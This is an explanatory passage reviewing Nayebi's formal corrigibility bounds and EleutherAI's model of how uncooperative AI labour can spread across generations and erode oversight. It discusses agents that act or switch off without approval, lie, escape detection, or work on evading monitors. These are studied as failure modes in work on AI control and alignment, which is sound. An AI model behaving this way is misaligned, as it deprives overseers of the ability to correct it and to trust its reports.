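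The agent still maximises a single total, so the strict order depends entirely on the weights and on the limit on usefulness. If a task could be worth 100 points, the agent might act without approval. The gaps between the weights must also be larger if side effects vary in size. If the smallest side effect scored −0.01 instead of −1, caution would need more than 200 times the weight of usefulness.

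A real agent would have to learn these scores and would make mistakes. Nayebi allows for two kinds of error. Model error is the largest gap, in any situation, between the learned total and the true one. Control error is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best plan. With safety margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, which are 3, 3 and 1 in the example,

chance of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (control error + 4 × model error).

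Failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or causing avoidable side effects. If the control error is 0.002 and the model error is 0.001, the probabilities of these three failures are at most 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.6%, respectively. Nayebi adds these limits using the union bound, so the total limit of 1% holds even if an agent that lies is also more likely to act without approval.

In the abstract, Nayebi describes the permitted error as a mean-squared error in each objective, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in the total, which is much harder to establish. Deference, the most important objective, also has the least room for error. With a model error of 0.001, the learned usefulness score could be off by 0.001 if everything else were exact, but the deference score could be off by only 0.000125.

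### Agents that create further agents

Nayebi extends the result to an agent that acts over many rounds and can create other agents. The limit on failure in round t is proportional to 1/γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, so it gets looser with every round. The agent gives little weight to distant rounds, so a plan can be nearly optimal overall and still have a high chance of failure later. If γ is 0.05, the limit grows 20-fold each round, and the limits for the first five rounds add up to about 168,000 times the limit for the first.

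A larger γ would slow this growth, but the proof also requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in a round. Nayebi writes that larger weights can achieve this for the first two margins if γ is below 1/2, and for the third if γ is below 1/3 at best. If γ is higher, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. However, the third margin can't exceed the weight on caution, and the rules for the weights make the largest possible score more than 4.5 times that weight. Meeting all the conditions at once without capping the rewards therefore requires a γ below 0.1, which is so low that the agent would hardly plan ahead.

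Nayebi also represents gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Even if none of the three failures occurs, the proof guarantees only that the meter has at most a 99% chance of passing 0.9 within 50 rounds.

The most restrictive assumption for a chain is that every new agent inherits the five objectives exactly. That may be reasonable when an agent starts copies of itself, but when one generation trains the next, the modeller is trying to find out whether the objectives survive.

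If an attacker changes an agent's objectives, no general method can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by considering an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computer program eventually stops. A method that worked for every agent would also determine whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible but doesn't rule out a later failure.

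Corrigibility is also not enough to make an agent beneficial. Nayebi gives the example of a perfectly corrigible agent whose overseer approves every action, including harmful ones. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the agent off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping.

Developers would need reliable measurements of all five objectives to use the framework. Nayebi thinks current measures of truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but not yet for agents that use tools for hours. If a single network learned all five scores from the same data, one gap in the data could distort several scores at once. In a version published in 2026, Nayebi writes that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

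### Misalignment and oversight as a system

Failure rates and error limits may change from one AI generation to the next, because misaligned systems can weaken the oversight meant to catch them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a model of this process in 2026. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it and it tends to make successors behave the same way.

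The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of counting generations. This avoids the problem of deciding how many updates make a generation, and it means that faster progress changes the dates but not the path. If u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, then

change in u = 1.75 × (uncooperative share of new labour − u).

New uncooperative labour comes from two sources. Some leaks from people and cooperative AI, who produce it by accident, and some comes from uncooperative AI reproducing itself. Fixes remove part of both:

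new uncooperative labour = (1 − f) × (leakage + k × u).

Here k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour, and f is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. The value of f depends on how many known problems have fixes, how many don't, and how many ways there are to escape detection. People and cooperative AI find problems and fix them. Ways to escape detection multiply as automation grows, and do so faster if uncooperative AI works on evasion.

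In EleutherAI's central estimates, k is 1, f starts at about 28%, and cooperative AI leaks 6.2% of its work. Suppose human labour has become negligible and u is 5%. Leakage adds 5.9 percentage points and reproduction adds 5, or 10.9 in total. Fixes remove 28% of this, leaving about 8% of new labour uncooperative. This is more than the current 5%, so u rises.

If f stayed at 28%, the uncooperative share u would settle at about 16%. In the full model, u settles at about 25% because its growth reduces f to about 19%. A model that treated oversight as fixed would underestimate the eventual value of u by more than a third.

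### What the forecast depends on

EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk. Any of these changes would bring the long-run share down to about 10% or less:

| Change from the central estimate | Size needed |
| --- | --- |
| Less leakage from cooperative AI | About half |
| Weaker reproduction by uncooperative AI | k below 0.7 |
| More effort on monitoring | About 3 times |
| Faster fixing of known problems | About 6 times |

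Even extremely fast fixing would leave the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have found. If leakage were 90%, keeping the share to just over 10% would take 30 times as much monitoring and fixing. The starting share makes no difference in the long run, even if the chain begins almost perfectly aligned.

The evidence for the most important inputs is weak. EleutherAI set k to 1 as a starting point and assumed that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring, but had no strong reason to choose 2 over 10. It estimated leakage by assuming that today's rate of misbehaviour is roughly stable. It also treated all current misbehaviour as able to spread to successors, though it says this is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread, the long-run share would be about 1.5%.

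The 25% is better read as a warning than as a forecast, because EleutherAI built the model for a small uncooperative share and a fixed safety policy. A larger share might fight back openly or prompt developers to spend much more on safety.

A constant k may also be too simple. If some kinds of uncooperative behaviour spread better than others, they will make up a growing share of the total, and the average k will rise. The same problem arises when an error shrinks in most dimensions but grows in one.

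To reflect the uncertainty, EleutherAI ran the model with many random combinations of inputs. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. Allowing leakage and reproduction to vary over time reduced the 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the variations were.

The simulation drew seven inputs independently, except that it excluded combinations in which oversight was changing too fast at the start. But some inputs could have a common cause. If alignment is harder than expected, for example, leakage might be high and evasion easy at the same time. The 35% therefore depends on an assumption about correlation as well as the range chosen for each input.

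Developers can learn something from the rate of observed misbehaviour. In the simulations, the chance of staying below 10% rose from 35% to 60% if the observed rate was no higher than today's by the time AI labour matched human labour, and fell to 29% if it was higher. But for every good path there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

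EleutherAI therefore recommends preserving old models and records of the work they did, and retesting the models with newer audits. Newer audits have tended to find more misbehaviour in the same Anthropic models. Once better audits stop finding more in an old model, developers will have a reasonable estimate of its true rate of misbehaviour, though perhaps only after the model has helped to build its successors.
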